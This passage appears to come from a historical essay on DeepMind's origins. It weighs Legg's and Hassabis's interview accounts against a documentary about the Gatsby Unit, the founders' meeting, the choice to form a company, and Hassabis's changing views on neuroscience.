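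So Hassabis and Legg had both held posts in a unit directed by one of the people behind the mathematics of DeepMind's first breakthrough. They need not have got the idea from him, since by 2010 Q-learning was in the standard textbook, Legg had worked on a closely related algorithm for his thesis, and Silver had a doctorate in reinforcement learning. But a viewer of the film would miss much about the Unit, including this connection. At Gatsby the same people worked on neuroscience and reinforcement learning, so the founders didn't have to leave one to find the other.

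### Interviews outside the film

Legg gave a much plainer account in an interview in New Zealand in 2018, six years before the film's premiere. He said that the meeting took place at the Gatsby Unit and that Hassabis introduced him to Suleyman. His account is stronger evidence for the place than anything in the film, because he was there and people are less likely to forget where they worked than who first mentioned a name to them. Olson's account agrees that Suleyman came in through Hassabis.

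Hassabis tends to talk about what came before Gatsby or after it. In October 2024, just after learning that he would share the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, he gave a phone interview to the Nobel Prize's website. In the transcript, *Demis Hassabis Interview* (2024), he describes DeepMind as an attempt to design the perfect environment for research, with experts from many disciplines and plenty of computing power. His model was Bell Labs, the research arm of an American telephone company. The disciplines he lists include machine learning, engineering, physics, biology and philosophy, but he doesn't mention neuroscience.

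The interviewer then asked whether it mattered that DeepMind wasn't a university. Hassabis didn't think so. He said that new fields need a lot of resources, in DeepMind's case computers, and that he saw no reason not to get the money from the private sector. This explanation is much closer to the reasons in Olson's book than to those in the film, and it doesn't mention embarrassment or hostile professors. The call was short and Hassabis had just said that his mind went blank, so it is weak evidence of what he considers important, but it shows that he can explain the choice of a company without criticizing academia.

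The quarrel came up again in June 2026, when Hassabis spoke to Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor at the Cannes advertising festival. According to a Chinese report of the conversation, ifeng Finance's *“Ninety Per Cent of Modern AI's Breakthroughs Came from Us!”* (2026), he recalled that an academic who worked on neural networks in 2010 was more or less committing career suicide. In the report's account, Hassabis and a small group of brain scientists refused to believe this and carried on with neural networks and reinforcement learning. His recollection hardly fits Gatsby, whose first director was Geoffrey Hinton, though it may have been true of many computer science departments. The description of the group as brain scientists may be the reporter's, and it suits Hassabis better than Legg, who started out as a mathematician and AI theorist.

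Hassabis has also changed how he talks about the brain since 2010. At the Summit he presented neuroscience as half of a method for building AGI. In the film and in the podcaster Harry Stebbings's interview, *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he presents the brain mainly as the only existence proof of general intelligence. He tells Stebbings that this is why an AGI should have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The argument gives people a reason to think AGI is achievable and a standard for judging when they have achieved it, but it doesn't depend on neuroscience research, since everyone already knew that people can think. In 2009, Legg made the more specific claim that particular findings about reward in the brain were hints about how to build a machine, which could more easily turn out to be wrong.

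Hassabis still takes one idea from neuroscience. According to ifeng Finance, at Cannes he connected DeepMind's video models with his 2007 research on the hippocampus and described human imagination as a kind of physics simulator. He did that research during his doctorate at the Institute of Neurology, two years before he went to Gatsby on a fellowship.
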